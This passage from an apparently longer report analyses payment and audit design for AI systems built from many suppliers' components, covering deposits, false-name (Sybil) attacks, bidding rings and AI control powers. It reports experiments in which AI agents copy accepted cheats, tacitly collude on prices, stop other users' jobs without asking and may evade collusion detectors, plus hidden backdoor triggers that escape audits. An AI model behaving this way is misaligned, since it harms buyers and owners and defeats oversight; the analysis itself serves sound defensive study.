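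An owner can choose between frequent audits and large deposits. If an expert review costs 30, auditing one batch in ten costs an average of 3 per batch, and auditing one in fifty costs 0.6. But the rarer audits require a larger deposit, which burdens suppliers, since 500 is as much as S's supplier earns in bonuses from 50 honest batches. Song and colleagues suggest deposits for their market but warn that they may exclude sellers with little money.

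Mistaken accusations also hurt honest suppliers. If the expert wrongly condemns one safe batch in every hundred examined, an honest supplier loses an average of 0.1 per batch under either arrangement. But with the larger penalty, the supplier loses 500 at once, which may put a small supplier out of business. Song and colleagues add that an audit must not treat unusual updates as evidence of cheating, or honest sellers who add noise for privacy will lose their deposits.

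It is less clear how penalties affect the models themselves. In one of Vaid's experiments, 96% of agents copied a cheat when the record showed it had been accepted. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, 68% still copied it. No supplier had a deposit at stake. A supplier with a deposit at stake would have a reason to test its models for copying cheats and to choose one that reports faulty tests, as Opus 5.5 did. Penalties probably have more effect on which models suppliers choose than on how a given model behaves.

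*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows that audits and penalties cannot deter every agent if the evidence of a violation does not survive. The auditor also has to test for the right thing. An expert who reads ordinary tax answers will almost never see the rare phrase that sets off a hidden behavior, so the chance of detection is close to zero and no realistic penalty can make up for that.

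The owner also has to know roughly how much a supplier could gain. The figure of 10 covers only the bonus for neglecting safety. If a competitor offered S's supplier 5,000 for the customer records in one batch, the owner would need a penalty of 250,000 to deter the sale at an audit rate of 2%. With a deposit of 100, even auditing every batch would not deter it.

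## One supplier posing as many

A supplier that loses its deposit can return under a new name or use several names at once. The fifth premise, that each payee is one party, rules out this kind of Sybil attack. On an open network, a new name may be no harder to get than a new email address.

A supplier using false names can collect extra payments and defeat checks that depend on independent parties. Suppose the owner sends every tax answer to three checkers, each of which misses 10% of mistakes. If the checkers are independent, only 0.1% of mistakes get past all three. If one supplier runs the same checker under three names, the owner pays for three checks and 10% of mistakes still get through.

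### Telling suppliers apart

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether a network could prevent this without a central authority to vouch for identities. The only direct way to show that two names belong to different parties is to set them a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles within a minute. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

- A party with ten times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can pass under ten names.
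- The network must test all names at the same time. Otherwise, a party can pass under one name and reuse the same computer for the next, as often as it likes.
- If the network accepts anyone vouched for by five existing names, a group that controls five names can admit any number of false ones.
- If members test newcomers at different times, even the weakest party can pass under different names with different members. With 100 honest members and five vouchers required, it can obtain 20 names.

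Douceur concluded that no large network could meet the conditions for preventing Sybil attacks without an authority, since participants would need nearly equal resources and everyone would have to run the tests at the same time. Some networks depend on an authority implicitly. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on whoever assigns the addresses, and a change in how they assign them can remove the protection.

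The owner of a composite system can act as a central authority and check each supplier's identity. An open network without one has to make false names unprofitable instead.

### False names in an auction

VCG makes honest bidding a dominant strategy when every bidder has one name. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) show in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* that this is no longer true when bidders can use several names.

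In their example, two items are for sale. Bidder 1 values each item at 7 and the pair at 14. Bidder 2 wants only the pair and values it at 12. Under VCG, each winner pays the value the other bidders lose because it took part. Bidder 1 wins both items and pays 12, the value bidder 2 would otherwise have gotten from them.

Now bidder 1 bids 7 for the first item under one name and 7 for the second under another. Both names win. Without the first name, bidder 2 would gain 12 and the second name would lose 7, so the first name pays 5. The second name also pays 5, and bidder 1 gets both items for 10.

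The same trick works on an owner who buys components. Suppose one supplier provides both the retriever R and the checker C, at no cost to itself. If it registers them as a single component, they add 100 − 40 = 60 to what the reasoner S produces alone, so VCG pays the supplier 60. If it registers them separately, VCG pays it their marginal contributions of 50 and 30, or 80 in total.

Yokoo and colleagues also prove that no other auction rule solves the problem, if it must always give the items to whoever values them most. The numbers above are enough to show why:

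1. Suppose two separate bidders each want one item and value it at 7, while bidder 2 still offers 12 for the pair. The two separate bidders must win. Either would still win with a value just above 5, so an honest rule can charge each of them only about 5.
2. A single bidder who values the pair at 14 can pose as those two bidders, so the rule can charge that bidder only about 10.
3. A bidder who values the pair at 11 should lose to bidder 2. But by claiming to value it at 14, that bidder wins and pays about 10, so lying is profitable.

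VCG remains safe against one supplier posing as many if each bidder adds less value the more other bidders there are, as with substitutes. In the earlier auction for a single checker, for example, a second bid from the winner could only lower its pay or leave it unchanged. The tax system as a whole doesn't meet this condition, because R and C are complements.

### Copies and splits under the Shapley value

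The Shapley value can reward false names too. Suppose two sellers offer the same data, which is worth 100 to the owner, and each gets 50. If one seller registers a copy of its data under a second name, each of the three names gets 33.3, so that seller collects 66.7. In *A Marketplace for Data*, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018) use this example to argue that data markets need a different standard of fairness, because copying data costs nothing. A seller using nine names against one honest rival would collect 90.

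When components need each other, a supplier gains by splitting its component. Suppose two parts are worth 100 together and nothing separately, so each gets 50. If one supplier divides its part into two pieces that are useless without each other, there are now three essential parts. Each gets 33.3, so that supplier collects 66.7. R's supplier could do this by registering its search program and its index of documents as separate components.

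The wrong trick backfires:

| Supplier | Pay with one name | Pay with two copies | Pay with two essential pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two sellers of the same data | 50 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| One of two essential parts | 50 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| The checker C | 11.7 | 6.7 | 16.7 |

The pattern depends on when a supplier gets its credit as the components join one at a time. Submitting two copies of a component moves the credit earlier in the order, because the first copy to join earns it and the second adds nothing. Splitting a component into two essential pieces moves the credit later, because the supplier earns nothing until both pieces have joined.

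A seller of common data does better by joining early, because only the first such seller adds anything. C adds the most once R and S are both in place, so it does better by joining late.

Paying by marginal contribution penalizes copying more and rewards splitting even more. If C's supplier registers a copy of C, removing either the original or the copy changes nothing, so both earn 0. If the supplier splits C into two essential pieces, the owner would lose 30 by removing either piece, so each piece earns 30 and the supplier gets 60.

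### Payments that resist copying

*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) looks for rules under which a seller never gains from copying its data. The Banzhaf value is one such rule. It averages what a component adds to each possible set of the other components, giving every set equal weight. If two sellers offer the same data, worth 100, each adds value only when the other is absent. That is true of half the sets, so each seller earns 50. If one seller adds a copy under a second name, each of the three names adds value only when the other two are absent, which is true of a quarter of the sets. Each name then earns 25, so the seller with two names still earns 50. Adding a third name would reduce its total to 37.5.

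But the honest rival's pay falls from 50 to 25. A seller could therefore use a copy to drive out a competitor at no cost to itself. The rule can't prevent this, because it treats one firm with two names exactly like two honest firms that happen to hold the same data.

The same paper also proposes a Robust Shapley value, which reduces the weights in Shapley's formula. It keeps the symmetry and linearity axioms, and a component that adds nothing still earns nothing. But it does not satisfy the efficiency axiom, so payments may total less than the value of the whole.

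*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) keeps Shapley's formula and changes how the market measures the value of a set of sellers. In one experiment, an honest seller had images of the digits 0 and 8, a second seller had images of 2 and 8, and the buyer wanted a model that recognized all three digits. When the market measured value by the model's accuracy, the second seller's total pay rose with each copy it registered, and the honest seller's fell. With the new measure, the two sellers earned the same amount.

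A payment rule can resist copying and still be vulnerable to other kinds of false names. In the earlier example, two essential parts each earn 50 under the Banzhaf value. One supplier could encrypt its part so that any two of three keys unlock it, then register each key as a separate component. A key then matters only when the other essential part and exactly one of the other two keys are present, which happens in a quarter of the possible sets of other components. Each key therefore earns 25, raising the supplier's total pay from 50 to 75.

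### The payout curve

Sometimes a network can measure how much work each name does, for example in hours of computing, and pay *f*(*x*) for an amount *x*. The shape of *f* determines whether false names are profitable.

A supplier that has done *x* + *y* units of work can report them under two names. This never increases its payment if the curve is superadditive, meaning *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x* + *y*) for all *x* and *y*. Two suppliers can also merge and report their work under one name. This never increases their total payment if the curve is subadditive, meaning *f*(*x* + *y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) for all *x* and *y*.

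Only pay proportional to work deters both splitting and merging. To deter both, the pay for any amount of work must equal the total pay for its parts. Two units must then earn exactly twice as much as one, half a unit must earn half as much, and so on for every fraction. Since pay is never negative, more work can't earn less, so the amounts between these fractions must be paid at the same rate.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, prove a similar result for a fixed pool of money, as in Bitcoin, where participants compete for each reward with computing power. Suppose a large supplier does half of the work, two small ones do a quarter each, and the pool is 100:

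| Pay in proportion to | Large supplier | Large supplier after splitting in two | Both small suppliers | Small suppliers after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Work squared | 66.7 | 50 | 33.3 | 50 |
| Square root of work | 41.4 | 50 | 58.6 | 50 |

Squared pay deters splitting but encourages merging, and square-root pay does the reverse.

Even proportional pay can encourage suppliers to combine if a lottery decides who gets paid. Bitcoin gives each reward to one randomly chosen winner, and a small participant might wait twenty years to win. Participants who dislike risk therefore gain by pooling their work and sharing the rewards. Chen and colleagues prove that no other lottery removes this incentive while also deterring participants from using false names. An owner can avoid the problem by paying every supplier its proportional share each time.

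Gauntlet squares its scores because Lidin and colleagues wanted someone with ten graphics chips to register one strong peer instead of ten weak ones. But squaring favors large suppliers over small, independent ones. Suppose one peer has ten chips, ten others have one chip each, and scores are proportional to chips. The large peer does half the work and receives 100/110, or 91%, of the pay. The ten small peers could raise their combined share from 9% to 50% by merging, so the rule pushes the network toward a few large suppliers.

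Squaring doesn't deter duplicated work. The proof that it deters splitting assumes that the false names together do no more measured work than the supplier did under one name. If two suppliers do equal work and one uploads its work again under a second name, the pool is divided among three equal scores, and the cheat receives two thirds of it under any payment curve.

Gauntlet fills this gap by assigning texts to each name, so a supplier with two names has to do two separate pieces of work. It also squares the scores, which makes it unprofitable for the supplier to split its chips between the names, and the two rules work best together.

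Giving each component a unique assignment is less useful when a supplier can easily do extra work. A retriever registered under five names can answer five separate sets of tax questions from one index with little added computation. The owner gets the answers it paid for, but they don't come from five independent sources.

### False sellers who coordinate

A supplier can also use false names to influence which work the owner accepts. In Song and colleagues' simulated market, the MartFL filter selects a dense group of similar updates and treats it as the consensus.

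In one experiment, a group of false sellers estimated the average honest update, then submitted nearly identical updates close to that average, with small random variations to hide their coordination. This dense cluster shifted the consensus toward the false sellers, so more of the honest updates, which vary more, looked like outliers. The false sellers could also shift their cluster away from a particular competitor's updates to get them rejected.

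MartFL accepted 80% of the false sellers when they had to estimate the honest average and 98% when they knew it exactly. It accepted about 42% of attackers who did not coordinate in this way.

The 98% is the share of false sellers that MartFL accepted, not their share of sales, though Song and colleagues describe it as a near-monopoly on revenue. If three of ten sellers were false and MartFL accepted honest sellers at the usual rate of 62.5%, the false sellers would make about 40% of the sales. The true figure was probably higher, because the attack works by getting honest updates rejected. Even so, three accepted false sellers could make most of the sales only if MartFL accepted fewer than three of the seven honest ones.

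### Putting a price on names

A network can also make each name expensive by requiring a deposit. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (Onobhayedo and Oamen, 2025) relies partly on deposits in its design for paying phone owners to help train a shared model. The design has not yet been implemented, but the paper offers a proof that false names are never profitable.

In this design, each name earns a base payment for taking part in a round of training, plus a share of a bonus for moving the model in a new direction. The size of the bonus depends on the sum of all updates, so splitting an update among several names doesn't change the total bonus. Extra names earn extra base payments, but each name needs a deposit. According to the proof, splitting can't be profitable as long as the deposit is at least as large as the base payment.

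By default, the deposit is $10 and the base payment is $0.01 per two-hour round. The proof treats the deposit as money spent, although a supplier gets it back unless it is caught breaking the rules. The real cost is the interest the deposit could have earned elsewhere, which is 50 cents a year at 5%. A supplier earns $43.80 a year in base payments for each name it enters in every round. Even a supplier that expected to lose the deposit eventually would earn it back in 1,000 rounds, or about 83 days.

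Elsewhere, in a proof about resubmitted updates, Onobhayedo and Oamen count only the interest on the deposit. They put it at about a cent per round, which is more than 400% a year on a $10 deposit.

The bonus is a second weak point, because the design divides it according to the size of each name's update. A supplier with an update of size 0.6 can split it into two updates of size 0.5 that partly cancel each other, submit them under two names, and get credit for 1.0. Onobhayedo and Oamen note that the sizes of the pieces can add up to more than the size of the whole, but leave this out of their final comparison.

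Their design also requires each device to prove it is genuine. If this limited every phone to one name, a supplier would need a new phone for each false identity, and that would deter them much more than a fee of 50 cents a year. But the phone's manufacturer would then be the kind of authority that Douceur thought necessary.

The design also gives participants votes on the rules, with "quadratic scaling" to limit the power of the rich. This usually means that a participant's voting weight is the square root of its stake. If so, a holder of 100 tokens can raise its votes from 10 to 100 by splitting the tokens among a hundred names. Bittensor counts validators' scores in direct proportion to stake, so splitting gains nothing, but the validators with the most stake decide the outcome.

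Deposits involve a similar trade-off, because a flat deposit per name is hardest on small suppliers. Song and colleagues suggest a deposit that rises with the amount of data a seller claims to have, which is fairer to small sellers. But a seller who split its data evenly among ten names would then deposit no more in total than if it used one name.

### Hiding the scores

Suppliers may not want their quality scores made public. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of paying participants who train a model together. The first publishes each participant's score and pays more for a higher one. In the second, participants prove cryptographically that they scored at least 50 out of 100 without revealing the score, and those who pass with equal stakes receive equal pay.

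Sendros and colleagues prove that hiding the scores increases the false names' share of the pay whenever honest participants do better work than the false names and both groups pass the threshold. Suppose 20 honest participants average 75 points, and one supplier runs ten false names that each score 50. With public scores, the false names earn 500 of the 2,000 points and receive 25% of the pay. With hidden scores, all 30 participants who pass are paid equally, so the ten false names receive 33.3%.

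The theorem assumes that every false name has as much stake as an honest participant. If a supplier had to split one participant's stake among its ten names, the hidden-score rule would pay them no more in total than it would pay one name. False names multiply the loss only if the supplier can afford a full stake for each, so the theorem is mainly about overpaying for poor work.

In an experiment with 30 participants, five were free-riders who submitted random noise, empty updates or old work. They received 10.3% of the pay when scores were public and 24.5% when scores were hidden. None of them was a copy of another participant, so the experiment doesn't directly test one supplier posing as many.

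Most of the damage appears to have come from the score, which measured how closely an update matched the average of all updates, including the one being scored. Honest updates shrank as the model improved, while the noise stayed the same size and made up a growing share of the average. In one run, the average score for noise rose from 6 at the start to 49 near the end, while honest scores fell from 72 to 28. By the last four rounds, only participants submitting noise passed the threshold, and they collected all the pay. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it applies only when honest participants pass.

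### Checking identities

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could completely eliminate false identities. The authority must ensure that each party has exactly one identity, which in practice requires a manual or in-person check. It must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

The owner of the tax service can check three suppliers with signed contracts easily and at little expense, but also has to find out who owns them, since one firm can set up several companies. A network that accepts hundreds of anonymous participants could do the same checks only by giving up the openness that attracted those participants.

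Even a perfect identity check doesn't guarantee that suppliers' work is independent. Checkers from three separately owned firms may run the same model and miss the same mistakes.

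## Competition and collusion among suppliers

Separately owned suppliers can still act together, which would violate the sixth premise, that payees act independently. If suppliers compete, the owner may get good results even though every component is biased. If they cooperate against the owner, a payment rule can fail even if honesty is each supplier's best individual choice.

### Good advice from biased advisers

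In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when a user can do as well with several biased AI providers as with one that fully shares the user's aims. In their example, a doctor asks AI models which drug to prescribe. Each model comes from a drug company and favors effective treatments, but it also favors its own company's drug.

Suppose three companies each make one drug and supply one model, and each model overrates its own company's drug by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of the three models' ratings then overrates every drug by 0.1. Since the error is the same for all three drugs, the average still ranks them as the doctor would.

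In general, let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's value for action *a* in situation *y*, and *Uᵢ*(*a*, *y*) the value that provider *i* places on it. The condition is that there are non-negative weights *wᵢ*, adding up to 1, and a constant *c* such that for every action and situation

| Σᵢ *wᵢ Uᵢ*(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*) | ≤ ε

With all three drug companies in the market, ε is 0. If the third company offered no model, the average of the other two companies' models would overrate their drugs by 0.15 and would not overrate the third company's drug. The best choice of *c* would then leave an error of 0.075.

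The user does not need to know the weights. In the simplest version of the model, each provider commits to a way of answering, and the user tests all the providers and picks the best. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned provider.

To prove this, suppose the user does more than 2ε worse than they would with an aligned provider. The user would then choose any provider that switched to the answers an aligned provider would give. In equilibrium no provider wants to switch, so each must like the current outcome at least as much as the aligned one. The same is true of the weighted average of their preferences. But that average matches the user's preferences to within ε, so the user can't prefer the aligned outcome by more than 2ε, which contradicts the assumption.

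In two other versions, the user talks to every provider. One assumes that an aligned provider could lead the user to the best action. The other allows for users who make mistakes, but its guarantee is very loose. With three possible actions, the formula requires about 90 trillion rounds of conversation to ensure, with 90% probability, that the user's estimates are within 0.1 of the truth. Real conversations could need far fewer rounds than this worst case, but the version in which the user picks one provider looks much more useful.

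Access to several biased sources is not enough if they don't compete. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge, a prosecutor and a defense lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the two lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defense lawyer identifies every innocent defendant but also presents half of the guilty ones as innocent. The judge then gets 5/3 on average. If the lawyers respond to each other, the judge gets 2 in every equilibrium.

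The providers in this model care about what the user does, not about being chosen or paid. They must also share some of the user's aims. If each drug company's AI model cared only about selling its own drug, the biases would still cancel, but none of the doctor's aims would be left. An owner whose suppliers want only money has to use payment to create a common interest, which again requires a good measure of what the owner wants.

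### Errors that suppliers share

Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could hold because developers all try to match the user's preferences but err in different directions. They prove that a large enough group of providers will meet the condition if their errors are independent and average out to zero. With 10 actions, 10 situations and a tolerated error of 0.1, their formula requires 415 providers for 95% confidence.

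The weak point is the assumption that components make independent errors. If a hundred components make independent errors with a typical size of 1, their average has a typical error of 1/√100 = 0.1. But if they also share a bias of 0.5, for example toward confident answers, every weighted average of their outputs keeps that bias.

A market with a hundred components may depend on only a few base models. If components built on the same base model made identical errors, a hundred components from four base models would do no better than four components, one from each. The typical error of their average would be 1/√4 = 0.5 times that of a single component.

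Adding randomness makes components differ without removing a tendency they share. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete eight jobs only if at least six chose option A and at least two chose option B. When each agent in a group saw a different random number, nine of the 24 groups succeeded. But the agents chose A about as often overall, 158 times out of 216 compared with 160 without the different numbers.

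The experiments by Collina and colleagues only partly test the condition. In the first, 100 versions of one model, each with a differently worded prompt, rated 1,000 moral scenarios. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. However, the "user" was the same model with the original prompt. In the second, the target was people's average movie ratings, and the best weighted average reduced the error by about 71%. A simple average did worse than the best single version. Averaging would have removed most independent errors, so this suggests that the versions shared a bias.

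A third test compared nine separate language models with real people's answers to opinion polls. A weighted combination of the models again came closer to those answers than any single model did. These results are averages over many questions, but the guarantee depends on the largest error in any situation.

### A bidding ring

Suppose two suppliers can check a batch of tax answers, at costs of 10 and 12. The owner hires the lower bidder and pays it the second-lowest bid, up to a ceiling of 50. If both bid their true costs, the cheaper supplier wins, receives 12 and makes a profit of 2.

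Now the two suppliers form a ring. The cheaper supplier still bids 10, but the other bids 50. The owner pays 50, and the ring has an extra 38 to divide. If they split it equally, the suppliers make 21 and 19 instead of 2 and 0.

Honest bidding is still a dominant strategy in this auction, but Novikov's formal definition covers only one participant changing its report at a time, not two who change their reports together and share the proceeds. The definition also allows the more expensive supplier to bid 50 at no cost to itself, since it would have lost with an honest bid anyway.

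The second-price rule even makes the ring stable, because the more expensive supplier could win only by bidding below 10, and it would then receive 10 for work that costs it 12. If the owner instead paid winners their own bids, the ring's chosen winner would have to bid close to 50, and its partner could bid 49 and make 37 instead of 19. A rule that works well against individual lies can therefore work poorly against collusion. VCG and the coupled rewards that Bergemann and colleagues propose have the same weakness.

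The ring still has to divide the money. The winner could keep all 38, and its partner could hardly ask the owner to make it share. But suppliers that meet in many auctions can avoid this problem by taking turns winning instead of paying each other.

Lowering the ceiling to 15 would reduce the ring's gain from 38 to 3, but to set it that low, the owner would have to know how little checking costs. An honest bid from a third supplier outside the ring, with a cost of 14, would also reduce the gain, from 38 to 2.

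### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can also keep prices high without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives figures for a market with four sellers. The competitive price, at which no seller would gain in a single round by changing its own price, is 1.33. The monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' joint profit, is 2.05. A seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 raises its profit for that round from 0.20 to 0.34. But if the others respond and prices fall to the competitive level, it earns only 0.08 per round and loses more in two such rounds than it gained from the price cut.

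In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested language models in such markets, where simple learning programs had already reached high prices. They had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximize long-run profit. The agents couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to coordinate, but they soon charged more than the competitive price. They often wrote about avoiding price wars in their notes, and small changes to the prompt affected how high prices rose. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that the three researchers claimed to be the first to study the question experimentally.

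Newer models behave similarly. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Two agents told to value future profits settled at an average price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive price of 1.47 for two sellers. Two agents told to consider only the current round settled at 1.47. With GPT-5-mini, two agents told to value future profits averaged 2.31, above the monopoly price of 1.92.

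Lee compared the cheapest models from four developers, with reasoning turned off or down to a minimum. Each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds. The second column shows how much of the possible gain over competitive profit the sellers captured:

| Sellers | Share of the monopoly gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude agents | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini agents | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek agents | 24% | 1.51 |
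| Four GPT agents | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude agents | 92% | 2.08 |
| One agent of each kind | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT agents earned little because they charged so much that customers stopped buying. Buyers did worse in this market than in any other, so sellers' profit alone is a poor measure of the harm.

Agents can also divide a market. In a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, two firms run by language models could each produce two goods. Each firm gradually withdrew from the good that its rival could make more cheaply. Some specialization saves costs, but it also leaves buyers of each good with only one seller. If one supplier of retrievers specialized in personal tax and another in corporate tax, each could charge the owner's ceiling price.

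*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Half of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion, and pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

The customers in these experiments could only buy or not buy, while the owner of a composite system can also set a price ceiling, change the auction or do some of the work in-house. But the experiments show that an owner can't assume suppliers' bidding programs will compete just because nobody has told them to collude.

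### Agents that get in one another's way

Separate agents may also fail to cooperate when cooperation would help everyone. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They tested five models in 77 scenarios across four settings. In one, up to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The table gives the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result:

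| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not | 7% | 2% |

Much of the problem was that nobody set priorities. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Adding a team leader told to rank jobs by value made teams of four and eight do better than the single agent.

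In another setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and often placed the order before reading a message with another user's request. Paliskara and colleagues reran teams that had failed. Of the Opus 5 teams, 46% succeeded on the second attempt, compared with 73% when the software blocked orders until the agent had read its messages.

Nobody paid these agents, and each served a different user, so the results don't show how suppliers paid from a common pool would behave. Being paid a share of the total might give agents a reason to set priorities, but it wouldn't make them read their messages in time. The owner of the tax service needs R, S and C to coordinate on the answers but act independently on what they charge.

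### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

In *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), Eric Drexler, who co-wrote the 1988 papers on agoric systems, disputed the common assumption that several highly capable AI systems would inevitably unite against their users. He argued that systems collude only if each has reason to, and that developers can create conditions in which they don't. Developers can use many systems with different training, knowledge and aims, limit what the systems remember and tell one another, and assign them opposing roles, such as proposing and criticizing plans. Collusion depends on the silence of everyone who could expose it, so one honest participant may be enough to defeat it.

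In the tax service, suppose S's supplier would gain 50 from getting a bad batch approved, and the owner pays 20 to the first checker that reports a real mistake. If there are two separate checkers, the supplier can bribe both to stay silent for a little over 40 and still profit. Adding a third checker raises the total to more than 60, so the bribe is no longer worthwhile. But if one firm secretly owns all three checkers, it can collect the reward only once, so a bribe of a little over 20 is enough.

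Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had argued the opposite a few months earlier in *AGI Ruin*. On this view, sufficiently advanced systems with different aims would do best by making a deal that excluded humans. They might be able to trust one another because they could reason about one another's code much better than humans could. If so, their different aims would affect only how they divided the gains.

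The experiments with today's models don't settle this disagreement. The pricing agents kept prices high without exchanging messages, so limits on communication may achieve less than Drexler hoped. But those agents all had the same role and all gained from high prices, while a checker that earns money by finding mistakes has different incentives. In Vaid's experiments, AI reviewers nearly always rejected the cheats that other agents copied from their teammates. This fits Drexler's expectation, although nobody offered the reviewers a share of the gains.

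### More suppliers and more varied ones

The simplest remedy is to have more suppliers. Keppo and colleagues tested markets with two to five patient agents. They compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but competition among more sellers should bring the price lower. Their market appears to match Lee's, so the last column recalculates the increase using the competitive price for each number of sellers:

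| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Above the competitive price for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

On this measure, four sellers overcharged about as much as two, and five still charged more than the competitive price. The five sellers never settled on a stable price. The table shows their lowest price in the final round, so their typical price was higher.

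Varied suppliers can reduce collusion, but the effect depends on how they differ. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient agent with one that considered only the current round, the price increase fell from 22% to 10%. Pairing the patient agent with a simple learning program reduced the increase to between 2% and 8%. Pairing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one left the increase at 21%, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

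Lee found no significant difference overall in sellers' profits between mixed and one-model markets. Gemini always opened at 3.00, and its rivals settled a few cents below it, so markets with Gemini and Claude were more profitable for sellers than markets with either model alone. Only the market with one agent of each kind was significantly less profitable, and that difference was no longer significant after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures.

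Lee's price figures are more encouraging for buyers. In all seven mixed markets, the average price was lower than the average for one-model markets with the same models. With one agent of each kind, it was 1.41, compared with 2.08 in the one-model markets. The difference is partly because GPT agents and some Gemini agents charged more than the monopoly price in one-model markets. An owner should still prefer suppliers with different base models, since variety also reduces shared errors, but should not rely on variety alone.

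### Limiting what suppliers know

To keep prices high, sellers need to notice when a rival undercuts them. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical products in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, much as when an owner hires only one checker. Agents that saw the full history of everyone's prices kept prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results, and changed their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds, ended up pricing close to cost. When Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a related market, the two changes that lowered prices the most were hiding the rival's prices and summarizing the history.

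The agents also discussed the rival in 96% to 99% of their notes when they had full histories and visible prices, but in only 3% to 6% when they had summaries and hidden prices.

Hiding prices doesn't always prevent collusion. In some of these markets, one agent saw everything and posted a high price, and an agent that couldn't see that price learned from its own profits to charge slightly less. Keppo and colleagues found that hiding the rival's past prices from one of two sellers reduced the increase from 22% to 7% with DeepSeek-R1 and from 57% to 42% with GPT-5-mini.

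An open network that records every bid on a public ledger lets a bidding ring check that its members bid as agreed, just as published scores would help colluding evaluators check on each other. An owner who runs private auctions can make this harder by keeping the losing bids secret.

Restricting messages between components reduces performance more. In the setting with a shared computing budget, it reduced Opus 5's result from 30% of the optimum to 7%. In a third setting, a clinic where agents could leave notes on patients' records, teams of four of the five models did as well or better without direct messages. An owner could therefore replace private messages with a shared record that the owner can read. But components can also hide signals in ordinary work, and S has to read R's documents to do its job.

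### Bans, sanctions and rewards for informers

Prompts that forbid collusion have had mixed results. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the agents' average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. In the experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a written ban made no reliable difference. In any case, the owner of a composite system usually can't write or inspect the prompts of its suppliers' bidding programs.

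Sanctions worked better. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a program that looked for signs of coordination in public market results and applied penalties from a published list. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. They also judged success by the pattern of market results, so some agents may have learned to avoid suspicious patterns without competing much harder.

Antitrust authorities also offer leniency or rewards to ring members who confess. In the two-member ring with an extra 38 to divide equally, each member gets 19. If the owner pays more than 19 to the first member that proves the ring exists, a member earns more by reporting it than by colluding in one auction. In a ring of four, each member's share of the same 38 would be only 9.5, so a smaller reward could break it. But if two suppliers expect to meet in 50 auctions, each one's share is worth 950, and the reward would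 have to exceed that.

A large reward for reporting collusion can tempt a supplier to stage a collusion ring under two names and report itself. The owner can prevent this by paying the reward out of the other ring members' deposits, so that the supplier loses at least as much under one name as it gains under the other. The reward then can't exceed those deposits.

Rewards for informers can't stop tacit collusion, because there is no agreement to reveal. None of Lee's agents had a message from a rival or a record of a side payment to offer as evidence. Against sellers like these, the owner has to limit the price directly, by lowering the ceiling, bringing in an outside supplier or doing the work in-house.

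## Who can redirect, stop or correct the whole

An owner needs power over the rules to lower a price ceiling or replace a supplier, and the seventh premise is that the owner keeps this power. It matters most when another premise fails. For example, an owner who discovers that customers have been giving high ratings to promises of refunds has to change the payment rule, and may want to stop the service until the new rule is ready.

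Control over a composite system consists of five powers:

1. See what the system does, and which component did it.
2. Change what the system pays for.
3. Exclude a component.
4. Halt the whole system.
5. Undo a result.

### What control of the payments gives

Whoever controls the payments can change what the system pays for or stop paying a component. How much control this gives them over the component depends on what it could earn elsewhere.

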